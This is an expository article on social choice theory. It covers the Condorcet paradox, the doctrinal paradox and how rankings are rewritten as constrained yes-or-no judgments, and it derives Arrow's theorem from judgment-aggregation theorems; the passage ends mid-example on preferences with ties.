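# Judgment aggregation, preference aggregation and voting: how they are related and which problems each suits

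## Ranking candidates and judging linked questions

Social choice theory is the study of methods for combining several people's views into one collective decision. In its most familiar problem, the election, voters rank candidates and a rule turns the rankings into a result. Preference aggregation and voting theory deal with problems of this kind. Judgment aggregation is a younger branch that starts from yes-or-no answers instead of rankings. The members of a court or committee answer several logically linked questions, so that some answers rule out others, and the group then needs its own set of answers.

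A single choice between two options causes little trouble. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority voting is the only procedure for such a choice that accepts every combination of votes, gives all voters equal weight, favours neither option and responds positively when a voter changes sides. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2004) describes two harder cases, in which a group faces three or more options or several linked questions at once. Majority voting can fail in both.

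### Rankings and pairwise majorities

Voters rank *alternatives*, such as candidates, policies or restaurants. Each voter submits a ranking, which puts every pair of alternatives in order and contains no cycles, so a voter who places a above b and b above c also places a above c. The string "abc" stands for a first, b second and c last. A *profile* is the list of each voter's ranking. A *preference aggregation rule* turns a profile into a collective ranking, whereas a *voting rule* uses it to select one or more winning alternatives and may leave the rest unordered.

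One natural method takes the alternatives two at a time. For each pair, count the voters who place the first above the second, and side with the larger number. This is *pairwise majority* voting, and an alternative that beats every other alternative in such contests is a *Condorcet winner*. The name honours the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician who analysed the method in 1785. Guilbaud (1952), in *Theories of the General Interest and the Logical Problem of Aggregation*, reproduces one of Condorcet's examples, with sixty voters:

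| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 23 | acb |
| 19 | bca |
| 16 | cba |
| 2 | cab |

If each voter names only a favourite, a comes first with 23 votes and c comes last with 18. In pairwise votes, c beats a by 37 to 23 and b by 41 to 19, so c is the Condorcet winner. Candidate b also beats a, by 35 to 25, so the pairwise majorities form a complete collective ranking, cba, the reverse of the order by first-place votes.

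Pairwise majorities can be inconsistent with one another. Suppose voter 1 ranks the alternatives abc, voter 2 ranks them bca and voter 3 ranks them cab. Voters 1 and 3 place a above b, voters 1 and 2 place b above c, and voters 2 and 3 place c above a. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle, known as a Condorcet cycle or the Condorcet paradox, so there is no collective ranking. There is also no Condorcet winner, because every alternative loses one contest.

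With three alternatives there are six possible rankings, so three voters can form 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. Guilbaud counted twelve that produce a cycle, or 5.6 percent. The share rises to 7.0 percent with five voters and approaches a limit just under 9 percent as the electorate grows. These figures assume that every ranking is equally likely, which would be true of few real electorates. Guilbaud used them as a benchmark, reasoning that if cycles occurred much more often than one time in ten, it would make sense to look for something in the group that was setting its members' opinions against one another.

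### Judgments and the three-judge court

In this literature, a judgment is the acceptance or rejection of a proposition. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) distinguishes it from a degree of confidence. A person may judge that rain is 70 percent likely, but they either make that judgment or don't.

The set of yes-or-no questions before the group is the *agenda*. A *judgment set* is one person's answers to these questions, or the group's. It is *complete* if it answers every question on the agenda, and *consistent* if all its answers could be true together. A profile here is a list of judgment sets, one for each individual. The *majority judgment* takes the majority's answer to each question separately. Endriss (2016) points out in *Judgment Aggregation* that the majority judgment is always complete if the number of people is odd and they all answer every question. It may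 still be inconsistent.

The standard example comes from Kornhauser and Sager's *The One and the Many* (1993). Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under legal doctrine, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
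| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge applies the doctrine correctly, but a court that adopted the majority's judgment on each question would hold that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant is not liable.

List and Pettit trace the result to who makes up each majority. Judges 1 and 3 find a contract, and judges 2 and 3 find a breach. Only judge 3 belongs to both majorities, so only a minority of the court finds both a contract and a breach. With more premises, the overlap can disappear. In their second example, three workers who own a company decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. A worker will agree only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these premises, so every premise passes by two to one, but all three workers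 reject the sacrifice.

The literature has two names for this problem. Legal scholars used *doctrinal paradox* to mean that two sensible procedures give different results, since a vote on the premises makes the defendant liable and a vote on the conclusion does not. The philosopher Philip Pettit introduced *discursive dilemma* for the more general problem that the group's answers, taken together, contradict one another. Mongin and Dietrich (2010) stress this conceptual difference in *An interpretive account of logical aggregation theory*. In a passage quoted by Grossi and Pigozzi (2012) in *Introduction to Judgment Aggregation*, they observe that the discursive dilemma treats all propositions alike, and so removes the distinction between premises and conclusion. That may be a questionable simplification for a court, whose doctrine specifies which findings are reasons and which is the verdict.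 For a general theory it is an advantage, and it also suggests further remedies. As List and Pettit note, a group could restore consistency by keeping the majority's verdict and overturning the majority on one of the premises.

### Two ways of linking the questions

The question of liability must be linked to the other two, and there are two ways to do this. The first is to build the link into the propositions. The agenda then consists of p ("there was a contract"), q ("there was a breach") and the compound proposition "p and q", which stands for liability. It is logically inconsistent to accept p and accept q while rejecting "p and q". The second is to treat liability as a simple proposition r and state the link separately, as the constraint that r is true if and only if both p and q are true.

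Both formats permit the same four patterns of answers, namely yes-yes-yes, yes-no-no, no-yes-no and no-no-no. Endriss, Grandi and colleagues explain in *Succinctness of Languages for Judgment Aggregation* that either format can express any non-empty list of permitted patterns, so a problem written in one always has a counterpart in the other.

Translating formulas into a constraint is easier than the reverse. Slavkovik (2016) describes the easier translation in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*. Each formula on the agenda gets a new symbol, and the constraint states the logical relations among the formulas. To translate a constraint Γ into formulas, we choose one pattern of answers that satisfies Γ. We then replace each proposition p on the agenda with "p or not Γ" if the chosen answer to p is yes, and with "p and Γ" if it is no. Anyone who departs from the chosen pattern on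 even one question is now logically committed to Γ, and once Γ holds, each new formula is equivalent to the proposition it replaced. The consistent patterns are therefore exactly those that Γ allows. However, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, some agendas of formulas have no equivalent constraint of comparable size.

The translation preserves the permitted patterns, but it doesn't settle which links the group should vote on. Slavkovik compares an agenda of three propositions, p, q and "if p then q", with an agenda of just p and q under the constraint "if p then q". A person voting on the first agenda may accept p and reject q if they also reject the conditional, but the constraint on the second agenda rules out that combination. In their 2004 paper, List and Pettit put the legal doctrine on the court's agenda as a fourth proposition. All three judges accept it, and the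 majority judgment then contains the doctrine, both premises and the denial of liability, which together are inconsistent in plain propositional logic.

A *rationality constraint* is a logical condition that each individual's judgment set must meet. A *feasibility constraint* is a logical condition that the collective judgment set must meet. In the contract case the doctrine serves as both, and Slavkovik's definitions use a single constraint for individuals and group alike. The two constraints can still differ, since a group may require more or less of its decision than of each member's opinions.

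### From Condorcet to List and Pettit

Condorcet's *Essai* of 1785 already contained the idea behind both models. Condorcet advised breaking a complicated decision into simple propositions and having each voter decide on every one, not "on the result alone". Pairwise majority voting applies this advice to elections. The philosopher and economist Mongin remarks in lecture slides that Condorcet aggregated "opinions" rather than preferences directly. Condorcet also saw that majority decisions on different propositions might conflict and, as a lesser evil, looked for the coherent opinion with the most votes behind it.

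The essay had few readers. According to the mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud, it infuriated John Stuart Mill, and the mathematician Joseph Bertrand dismissed it as illegible and useless. Interest revived after 1951, when the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem showing that the difficulty extends well beyond pairwise majority voting. Arrow lectured on the subject in Paris in June 1952, at an institute where Guilbaud was an assistant head. Monjardet recounts in *Liminary on Guilbaud's 1952 paper* that Guilbaud's article appeared in the same journal issue as the lecture.

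Guilbaud called the general difficulty "the logical problem of aggregation". He explained that any logical relation among propositions amounts to a list of forbidden combinations of answers, and that majority votes on each question can produce one of these combinations. This cannot happen with two propositions, but it can with three. In the basic case, each of three people answers no to a different one of three questions and yes to the other two. The majority then answers yes to all three, even if that combination is forbidden. Guilbaud saw the same structure in statistics. If each side is averaged separately across several right-angled triangles, the three averages will not generally form a right-angled triangle.

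In the article, Guilbaud also proved a theorem about consistent sets of propositions, similar to Arrow's. *Guilbaud's 1952 theorem on the logical problem of aggregation* reconstructs the proof and presents it as an anticipation of judgment aggregation. The theorem had little effect at the time. Monjardet writes that English-speaking readers cited the article mainly for its formula for the frequency of cycles.

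The modern field grew instead out of law. Kornhauser and Sager (1986) objected that theories of adjudication focused on appeal courts but ignored that these courts decide as groups. Their 1993 article supplied the contract case and suggested that judges hold a "metavote" on which method to use. Pettit then argued that the problem arises in any group that reasons together about connected questions. In 2002 List and Pettit gave the subject its formal framework and proved an impossibility theorem showing that other rules besides majority voting also run into difficulty.

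The two paradoxes resemble each other closely. If the three voters in the cycle are asked whether a is above b, whether b is above c and whether c is above a, each says yes to two questions and no to one, and each says no to a different question. The three judges' answers form the same pattern if they are asked whether there was a contract, whether there was a breach and whether the defendant is *free* of liability. In both cases, a majority says yes to each question, but the three yes answers are inconsistent with one another.

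However, the logical constraints on the answers differ. Rankings of three alternatives permit six of the eight possible combinations of answers, while the contract case permits only four. The answers may also differ in kind. Kornhauser and Sager held that two people can have opposed preferences without either being wrong, whereas two people with opposed judgments must both accept that at least one of them is mistaken. In 2004, List and Pettit compared their own theorem with Arrow's and called the two "related, but not identical". Whether the cycle and the court's dilemma are the same problem therefore depends first on whether a ranking can be rewritten as a set of yes-or-no answers without losing anything.

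## How a ranking becomes a set of yes-or-no judgments

In the example with sixty voters, as translated by the Mathematical Association of America, Condorcet counted the votes for propositions such as "B is better than A", took the majority's side on them, and combined the results into one system, which amounts to a vote for C. A general method needs a fixed list of questions and an exact statement of which combinations of answers form a ranking.

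### The questions and the constraint

A ranking becomes a set of yes-or-no judgments when we ask, for every ordered pair of different alternatives x and y, whether x is better than y. These questions form the *preference agenda*. A voter who ranks x above y accepts the proposition that x is better than y, written xPy. This treats a preference as a judgment about which alternative is better, an interpretation not everyone shares.

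Some combinations of answers make no sense as a ranking. Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, exclude them with three conditions, which must hold for all alternatives x, y and z:

| Condition | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | xPy → ¬yPx | If x is better than y, then y is not better than x. |
| Connectedness | x ≠ y → (xPy ∨ yPx) | Of two different alternatives, one is better. |
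| Transitivity | (xPy ∧ yPz) → xPz | If x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z. |

Together, these conditions make up the *ranking constraint*. Conditions of this kind come from the logical theory of relations. Arrow learnt that theory as an undergraduate from the logician Alfred Tarski, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*.

Asymmetry rules out answering yes to both xPy and yPx, and connectedness rules out answering no to both. The answer to one question therefore settles the other, so half the questions are redundant. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties* (Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues, 2015) keeps one question for each pair and uses yPx as shorthand for "not xPy". Asymmetry and connectedness then hold automatically, and only transitivity has to be imposed.

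### Why nothing in the ranking is lost

Strict rankings (those without ties) correspond one to one with complete judgment sets that meet the ranking constraint. For one half of the proof, we start with a ranking and answer yes to "is x better than y?" exactly when x ranks above y. This answers every question, and the answers satisfy all three conditions. Two different rankings order at least one pair differently, so they produce different judgment sets.

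The other half starts from a complete judgment set that meets the constraint and recovers a ranking from it. Let x beat y if the set contains xPy, and let each alternative's score be the number of alternatives it beats. If x beats y, then by transitivity x also beats everything that y beats. Since x also beats y, and y cannot beat itself, x has a higher score than y. By connectedness, one of any two alternatives beats the other, so no two scores are equal. Listing the alternatives from the highest score to the lowest therefore gives a strict ranking, in which x stands above y exactly when the judgment set contains xPy.

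A collective judgment set converts back into a ranking in the same way if it meets the constraint, but the majority judgment may not meet it.

### Three alternatives, eight combinations

With alternatives a, b and c, the shorter format has three questions. Each has two possible answers, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations:

| a better than b? | a better than c? | b better than c? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
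| yes | yes | yes | abc |
| yes | yes | no | acb |
| yes | no | yes | cycle: a over b, b over c, c over a |
| yes | no | no | cab |
| no | yes | yes | bac |
| no | yes | no | cycle: a over c, c over b, b over a |
| no | no | yes | bca |
| no | no | no | cba |

Six of the eight combinations are the possible rankings of the three alternatives. The other two are cycles, one in each direction, and they are the only combinations that transitivity excludes.

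Endriss (2022), in *Embedding Preference Aggregation*, puts the Condorcet profile through the same three questions:

| | a better than b? | a better than c? | b better than c? | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | yes | yes | yes | abc |
| Voter 2 | no | no | yes | bca |
| Voter 3 | yes | no | no | cab |
| Majority | yes | no | yes | none |

Each voter's answers match one of the six rankings, but the majority's answers form the first of the two cycles. In these terms, the Condorcet paradox is an inconsistent majority judgment. Condorcet called such a result a "contradictory system", and in the MAA translation he explains that it can arise only when the voters' opinions are uncertain. In the sixty-voter example, by contrast, the majority answers no to all three questions, which is a permitted combination, corresponding to the ranking cba.

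### How the agenda grows

With m alternatives, there are m(m − 1)/2 yes-or-no questions, one for each pair. *Models of Manipulation on Aggregation of Binary Evaluations* (2012) gives this count. Slavkovik's lecture notes give m(m − 1) for the same agenda because they list each proposition and its negation separately. There are as many permitted judgment sets as rankings, which is m! (m × (m − 1) × … × 1).

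| Alternatives | Questions | Combinations of answers | Permitted judgment sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 |

With three alternatives, three quarters of the possible combinations of yes-or-no answers correspond to rankings. With four, three eighths do, and with ten, only about one in 9.7 million does. The judgment format is also longer, because a ranking of ten names becomes 45 answers. Voters need not do more work, since a clerk or a computer can fill in the answers from their rankings.

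The constraint grows more slowly, because longer cycles need no separate conditions. Every long cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a. If a beats c, then a, c and d form a cycle, and if c beats a, then a, b and c do. It is therefore enough to exclude the two possible cycles for every three alternatives, which makes 8 forbidden patterns for four alternatives and 240 for ten.

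### Ties

So far no voter has been indifferent between two alternatives. Two sources seem to contradict each other on whether yes-or-no judgments can represent such indifference. Slavkovik states that the standard method cannot represent weak orders (rankings that may contain ties), while Dietrich and List state that a similar embedding works for weak preferences too.

Both statements are correct, because they concern different agendas. Slavkovik's has one question per pair, on which "no" to "is a better than b?" means that b is better than a. A voter who thinks the two equally good has no truthful answer. Leaving the question blank would make the judgment set incomplete, and it would also fail to distinguish indifference from having no opinion. Dietrich and List's agenda has separate propositions for the two orders of each pair. These are redundant for strict rankings, but they become useful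 once the relation changes from "better than" to "at least as good as". The two answers can then combine in four ways:

| a at least as good as b? | b at least as good as a? | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | a is better |
| no | yes | b is better |
| yes | yes | a and b are equally good |
| no | no | a and b are not comparable |

A ranking that allows ties excludes the last row. A voter who likes a and b equally and puts both above c answers yes to both questions about a and b. The voter also accepts that a and b are each at least as good as c and rejects the two reverse propositions. There are thirteen such rankings of three alternatives: six without ties, three with a tie for first place, three with a tie for last place and one in which all three are equal.

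In *Judgment Aggregation with Rationality and Feasibility Constraints*, Endriss (2018) builds a model on questions of the form "Is x at least as good as y?" Each alternative is also compared with itself, so three alternatives give nine questions. The answers form a ranking, possibly with ties, if they satisfy completeness (at least one yes for every pair) and transitivity. Adding antisymmetry, which forbids a yes in both directions between two different alternatives, leaves only the strict rankings. Antisymmetry must apply only to different alternatives because every alternative is at least as good as itself.

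Endriss also applies all nine questions to the Condorcet profile. The majority accepts that a is at least as good as b, b as c, and c as a, and it rejects the three reverse propositions. The cycle therefore does not depend on the shorter format. The majority judgment violates even the winner constraint, which requires only that one alternative be above all the others.

### Partial rankings and groupings

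Changing the constraint lets the same kind of agenda represent a different kind of opinion. Suppose a committee member compares job applicants on research and teaching, and judges one better than another only if that applicant is ahead on both. Two applicants with opposite strengths are then not comparable. Dropping connectedness allows such gaps, and the judgments then form a *partial order*.

With "better than" questions, a partial order needs only asymmetry and transitivity. Two noes then mean that neither applicant is better, but they don't show whether the applicants are equal or not comparable. With "at least as good as" questions, all four rows of the table above are possible, so two yeses mean the applicants are equal and two noes mean they are not comparable. Both versions need two questions per pair, because a no in one direction no longer implies a yes in the other.

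An *equivalence relation* sorts items into groups, as when several people classify the same documents by subject. The question becomes "does x belong with y?", and Dietrich and List's conditions are reflexivity (every item belongs with itself), symmetry (if x belongs with y, then y belongs with x) and transitivity. Because of symmetry, one question per pair is again enough, although "no" now means the items are in different groups.

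| Relation | Conditions | Permitted judgment sets for three items |
|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | asymmetry, connectedness, transitivity | 6 |
| Ranking with ties | completeness, transitivity | 13 |
| Strict partial order | asymmetry, transitivity | 19 |
| Partial order with ties | reflexivity, transitivity | 29 |
| Grouping | reflexivity, symmetry, transitivity | 5 |

Majority voting can fail on groupings as well. Suppose one person puts documents a, b and c in a single group, a second groups only a with b, and a third groups only b with c. Majorities of two to one hold that a belongs with b, that b belongs with c, and that a does not belong with c. No grouping fits all three judgments.

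Constraints can describe simpler ballots too. In approval voting, each voter marks the candidates they find acceptable. Endriss represents such a ballot as a ranking with ties that has at most two levels, with approved candidates above the others. Three candidates allow eight approval ballots but only seven such rankings, because approving everyone and approving no one both produce a tie among all three.

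Endriss and Grandi (2016), in *Graph Aggregation*, treat all these relations as directed graphs, which are points joined by arrows. An arrow runs from x to y for every accepted proposition about x and y. They describe graph aggregation as more general than preference aggregation and less general than judgment aggregation. Judgment aggregation also covers questions that aren't about how two items are related, such as the court's question of whether there was a contract.

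### Strength of preference and comparisons of welfare

Dietrich and List limit their claim to the *ordinal* part of social choice theory, which uses only each person's ranking of the alternatives. The embedding does not cover the part that works with *cardinal* welfare, where numbers show how well off each person would be and the gaps between the numbers matter.

Suppose three people choose between a and b, with the following levels of welfare:

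| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 51 | 50 |
| Person 2 | 51 | 50 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 102 | 200 |

On the preference agenda, persons 1 and 2 answer that a is better and person 3 answers that b is better. The majority favours a, although b gives almost twice the total welfare. The answers would be the same if person 3 preferred b by a single point. The rankings already omit the size of the welfare differences, so translating them into judgments does not lose that information.

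In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) go beyond yes-or-no questions and let an issue take many values, such as grades or quantities, so a person could report a number for each alternative. They caution that an average is meaningful only if the scale is not arbitrary. For example, if the choice between a linear and a logarithmic scale for earthquake severity is arbitrary, the average of experts' estimates has no meaning independent of that choice.

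Welfare also raises the problem of comparing one person with another. Suppose we divide person 3's figures by 100, so that a gives 0 and b gives 1. Person 3 still prefers b, and the relative sizes of any gaps on that person's scale stay the same, but the totals become 102 for a and 101 for b, which reverses the result. Adding up welfare therefore requires a common unit for different people as well as a measure of how strongly each person prefers one alternative to another.

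## Arrow's theorem derived from a theorem about judgments

Arrow's theorem applies to every preference aggregation rule, not only to pairwise majority voting. Arrow allowed ties, but the version for strict rankings is simpler and carries over to judgments exactly. It concerns rules for three or more alternatives and a finite group of at least two voters, and it imposes four conditions:

- *Universal domain*: the rule accepts every profile of strict rankings.
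- *Collective rationality*: the result is always a strict ranking.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective order of two alternatives depends only on how each voter orders those two.
- *Weak Pareto principle*: if every voter places x above y, the collective ranking does too.

The only rules that meet all four are dictatorships, in which one fixed voter's ranking is always the collective ranking, whatever the others submit.

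Independence is the least obvious of the four conditions, and some familiar rules, including the Borda count, violate it. With three alternatives, the Borda count gives two points for a first place, one for a second place and none for a last place. If three voters rank abc and two rank bca, b has 7 points and a has 6. If the two voters then switch to bac, a has 8 points and b still has 7. The collective order of a and b has reversed, although every voter still orders a and b as before.

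### Matching the conditions

Dietrich and List derive Arrow's theorem from a theorem about judgments on any suitable agenda. Once we rewrite rankings as answers on the preference agenda, each part of Arrow's framework has a counterpart:

| Preference aggregation | Judgment aggregation |
|---|---|
| Strict ranking | Complete and consistent judgment set |
| Three or more alternatives | Strongly connected agenda |
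| Universal domain | The rule accepts every profile of complete and consistent judgment sets |
| Collective rationality | The group's judgment set is always complete and consistent |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Independence: the group's answer to a question depends only on individuals' answers to that question |
| Weak Pareto principle | Unanimity: if everyone accepts a proposition, so does the group |
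| Dictator | A person whose judgment set is always the group's |

By their Theorem 2, a rule on a strongly connected agenda meets universal domain, collective rationality, independence and unanimity if and only if it is a dictatorship. A dictatorship meets all four conditions because it copies one person's consistent answers. The proof that no other rule does depends on how the questions constrain one another.

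### Strongly connected agendas

An agenda is *strongly connected* if it is both minimally connected and path-connected. In both definitions, rejecting a proposition counts as accepting its negation. Both also use *minimally inconsistent* sets, which are sets of propositions that cannot all be true but become consistent if any one is removed. An example from the contract case is the set containing "there was a contract", "there was a breach" and "the defendant is not liable".

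*Minimal connectedness* requires the agenda to contain a minimally inconsistent set of at least three propositions. The agenda must also contain a minimally inconsistent set that becomes consistent when we negate an even number of its members. The contract agenda meets both conditions. The set above has three members, and negating its two premises gives "no contract, no breach, not liable", which is consistent.

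An agenda of unrelated questions fails the first test, since the only way to be inconsistent is to accept both a proposition and its negation. The agenda p, q and "p if and only if q" fails the second test. Answering yes, yes and no is inconsistent, and reversing any two of those answers gives another inconsistent combination.

An agenda is *path-connected* if a chain of conditional entailments leads from every proposition on it to every other, leaving aside propositions that are necessarily true or false. One proposition *conditionally entails* another if accepting the first forces us to accept the second, given some further propositions on the agenda. These further propositions must be consistent with the first proposition and with the negation of the second. For example, "a over b" conditionally entails "a over c", given "b over c".

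With three alternatives, the preference agenda has both properties. The cycle "a over b, b over c, c over a" is a minimally inconsistent set of three, and reversing its first two members gives the ranking cba. For path-connectedness, a single loop runs through all six propositions:

| From | To | Given |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | a over c | b over c |
| a over c | b over c | b over a |
| b over c | b over a | c over a |
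| b over a | c over a | c over b |
| c over a | c over b | a over b |
| c over b | a over b | a over c |

With more than three alternatives, every three of them have a loop of this kind. Loops that share a pair of alternatives join up, so chains reach every comparison. With only two alternatives, there is a single question and no inconsistent set of three. Majority voting among an odd number of people then meets all four conditions.

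### Why only one person remains

The proof tracks which sets of people, called coalitions, can get a proposition accepted. Under independence, whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on who accepts it. A coalition *wins* a proposition if the group accepts it whenever the coalition's members, and no one else, accept it. By unanimity, the coalition of everyone wins every proposition. Because the group must accept exactly one of a proposition and its negation, a coalition wins a proposition exactly when the remaining people do not win its negation.

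**A coalition that wins one proposition wins them all.** Suppose coalition C wins "a over b". Let its members rank abc and everyone else rank bca. The group places a above b because C wins that comparison, and b above c because everyone does. It must then place a above c, although only the members of C do so. By independence, this holds however people rank the other alternatives, so C also wins "a over c". The same argument works for any conditional entailment on any agenda, and path-connectedness extends the result to every proposition. Nehring and Puppe (2010) call the corresponding step of their proof in *Abstract Arrowian Aggregation* the "Contagion Lemma".

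**Adding members to a winning coalition leaves it winning.** Suppose C wins and D contains C along with some other people. If D did not win, the people outside D would. Consider this profile:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Members of C | bca |
| Members of D who are not in C | cba |
| Everyone outside D | cab |

Only the members of C place b above c, and C wins, so the group does too. Only the people outside D place a above b, and by assumption they win, so the group also places a above b. Everyone places c above a, so the group does too. These rankings form a cycle, which collective rationality forbids, so the assumption is false and D must win.

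The profile uses the second part of minimal connectedness, because the middle row reverses two members of the cycle a over b, b over c, c over a. On some agendas, the smallest even number of members we can reverse to get a consistent set might be four or more. The people in the middle row then reverse all of them, and the group ends up with either the whole inconsistent set or a version with two fewer reversals. That version would have to be consistent, which contradicts the choice of the smallest number.

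**The overlap of two winning coalitions also wins.** Suppose C and D both win, and voters submit these rankings:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Members of both C and D | bca |
| Members of D only | abc |
| Everyone outside D | cab |

Exactly the members of D place b above c, so the group does too. Everyone except those in D but not in C places c above a. These voters include all of C, so they win as well, and the group places c above a. The group therefore places b above a. Only the voters in both C and D place b above a, so the overlap of the two coalitions wins.

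The three rankings in this table are those of the Condorcet paradox, and majority voting fails at this step. With three voters, any two form a winning coalition, but two different pairs share only one voter, who cannot win alone.

In a finite group, repeating the last step shows that the overlap of all winning coalitions also wins. The overlap cannot be empty, because the coalition of everyone wins and its complement, the empty coalition, therefore loses. So the overlap has a member, j, who belongs to every winning coalition. If j accepts a proposition, the people who reject it do not include j and cannot win, so the group must accept it. The same holds for every proposition, so j is a dictator.

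The assumption that the group is finite is necessary. Grossi's *A Crash Course in Judgment Aggregation* describes a rule for infinitely many people that is consistent, complete and unanimous, treats all propositions alike, and has no dictator. Its winning coalitions have all the other properties in the proof, but no person belongs to every one of them.

### Why the contract case escapes

The contract agenda is minimally connected but not path-connected. "Liable" entails "contract", and given a breach, "contract" entails "liable". If the defendant is not liable, "contract" entails "no breach", which is a link from a yes to a no. *Aggregation of binary evaluations* (Dokow and Holzman 2010) lists ten such links, and none leads from a no to a yes. A coalition that can secure a yes can therefore also secure a no, but the reverse need not hold.

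This allows a rule that treats yes and no differently by accepting a proposition only if everyone accepts it, and otherwise accepting its negation. For the three judges, the rule gives no contract, no breach and no liability. These answers are consistent, and they differ from each judge's answers on at least one question, so there is no dictator. The rule also satisfies independence and unanimity.

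It is always consistent because each minimally inconsistent set on this agenda contains at most one no. Suppose the group's answers included such a set. Every judge would have given the yes answers in it, and at least one judge would have given the no. That judge would have accepted the whole set, which the rationality constraint rules out.

This gives a court little freedom. Dokow and Holzman report that every rule meeting the four conditions here requires unanimity, either in the whole court or in some fixed part of it. If that part is a single judge, the rule is a dictatorship. If the rule treats all judges alike, a nine-member court needs nine votes to find that there was a contract, and a single judge can block liability.

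The rule fails for rankings. Suppose one voter ranks acb, another ranks bac, and the propositions are "a over b", "b over c" and "a over c". Only "a over c" is accepted by both voters, so the group accepts it and rejects the other two. Rejecting those two means ranking b over a and c over b, which forms a cycle with a over c.

Choosing a different default order for each pair would not help. Each default belongs to one of the two possible cycles, so at least two of the three defaults belong to the same one. If different voters support those two defaults and everyone agrees on the third answer in that cycle, the result can again be a cycle.

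The rule fails in a different way if we ask about both orders of each pair. When voters disagree about a and b, it rejects both "a over b" and "b over a", which violates connectedness. Partial orders need not be connected, so in their case the rule can leave the pair unordered. Dietrich and List note that agendas for partial orders and equivalence relations are minimally connected but need not be path-connected.

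The impossibility also applies to the court example after a small change. Dokow and Holzman add a fourth proposition, which is true if at least one of the two premises is true. Suppose one judge finds only a contract and another finds only a breach. Both accept the new proposition, so under the unanimity rule the court accepts it but rejects both premises, which is inconsistent. On this larger agenda, only dictatorships meet the four conditions.

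### Which agendas leave only a dictator

Several theorems connect judgment aggregation with Arrow's result, and they place different conditions on the rule. The ranking theorem in List and Pettit's 2004 paper does not assume unanimity, but it requires the rule to treat all people alike and all propositions alike. These are strong requirements, since a rule can avoid dictatorship and still give some voters more weight than others.

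Nehring (2002), in *Arrow's Theorem as a Corollary*, came closer to Arrow's conditions. Nehring objected that the existing direct proofs left Arrow's theorem an isolated result, and derived a version of it from a general theorem developed with Clemens Puppe. That theorem adds *monotonicity*, which requires the group to keep its answer if a person switches to that answer. Under this condition, path-connectedness alone determines whether non-dictatorial rules exist. Nehring and Puppe call the property *total blockedness*, which is equivalent to path-connectedness on finite agendas.

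Dietrich and List's theorem drops monotonicity, as Arrow's did. Dokow and Holzman independently proved that their agenda condition is necessary as well as sufficient. For a finite agenda and at least three people, dictatorship is the only possibility if and only if the agenda is path-connected and has a minimally inconsistent set that can be made consistent by negating an even number of its propositions. Path-connectedness already guarantees an inconsistent set of three, so that requirement need not be listed separately.

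Proving necessity requires finding a non-dictatorial rule whenever either property is missing. Where path-connectedness fails, the propositions split into two parts with no conditional entailment from one part to the other. One person can then decide the questions wholly within one part, and a second person can decide those wholly within the other. Where a proposition and its negation lie in different parts, the rule accepts one of them only if everyone does, and otherwise accepts the other. Such a rule has no overall dictator, but it may be close to dictatorial. Endriss gives the example of adding an unrelated question to the contract agenda. One judge could dictate every answer about the contract while a majority decides the extra question.

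Where the even-number property fails, Dokow and Holzman use the *parity rule*, which accepts a proposition if an odd number of people do. Take the agenda p, q and "p if and only if q":

| | p | q | p if and only if q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Person 2 | yes | no | no |
| Person 3 | no | yes | no |
| Parity rule | no | no | yes |

The result is consistent, but the group rejects p with two supporters and would have accepted it with one. Dokow and Holzman call this escape from dictatorship "narrow and unattractive". Monotonicity rules it out, which is why Nehring and Puppe need no second agenda condition. Rankings also rule it out, because an agenda that allows it always has a power of two as its number of permitted judgment sets, and m alternatives have m! rankings, which is not a power of two when m is three or more.

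| Theorem | Conditions besides universal domain and collective rationality | Where the impossibility holds |
|---|---|---|
| List and Pettit | Independence, equal treatment of propositions, equal treatment of people | Rankings of three or more alternatives |
| Nehring | Independence, unanimity, monotonicity | Rankings with ties |
| Nehring and Puppe | Independence, unanimity, monotonicity | Exactly the path-connected agendas |
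| Dietrich and List | Independence, unanimity | Strongly connected agendas |
| Dokow and Holzman | Independence, unanimity | Exactly the strongly connected agendas, if finite |

The last two theorems need unanimity. Without it, a rule could always return the same ranking, or always return the reverse of one person's ranking, which is itself a ranking. In *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity*, Filmus extends Dokow and Holzman's result to rules that need not respect unanimity, and has checked the main results in the proof assistant Lean.

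Conversely, Porello (2010), in *Ranking judgments in Arrow's setting*, obtains List and Pettit's theorem about ranking judgments as a corollary of Arrow's theorem.

### Why the result with ties is weaker

When rankings may contain ties, the agenda consists of propositions of the form "x is at least as good as y". Dietrich and List point out that the independence and unanimity conditions on judgments are then stronger than Arrow's versions. A theorem that assumes stronger conditions excludes fewer aggregation rules, so theirs implies only a slightly weaker form of Arrow's theorem.

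Take a rule that places a above b if more people strictly prefer a to b than b to a. In the first profile below, one person prefers a and the other two are indifferent. In the second, the other two prefer b:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First profile | a over b | tie | tie | a over b |
| Is b at least as good as a? | no | yes | yes | no |
| Second profile | a over b | b over a | b over a | b over a |
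| Is b at least as good as a? | no | yes | yes | yes |

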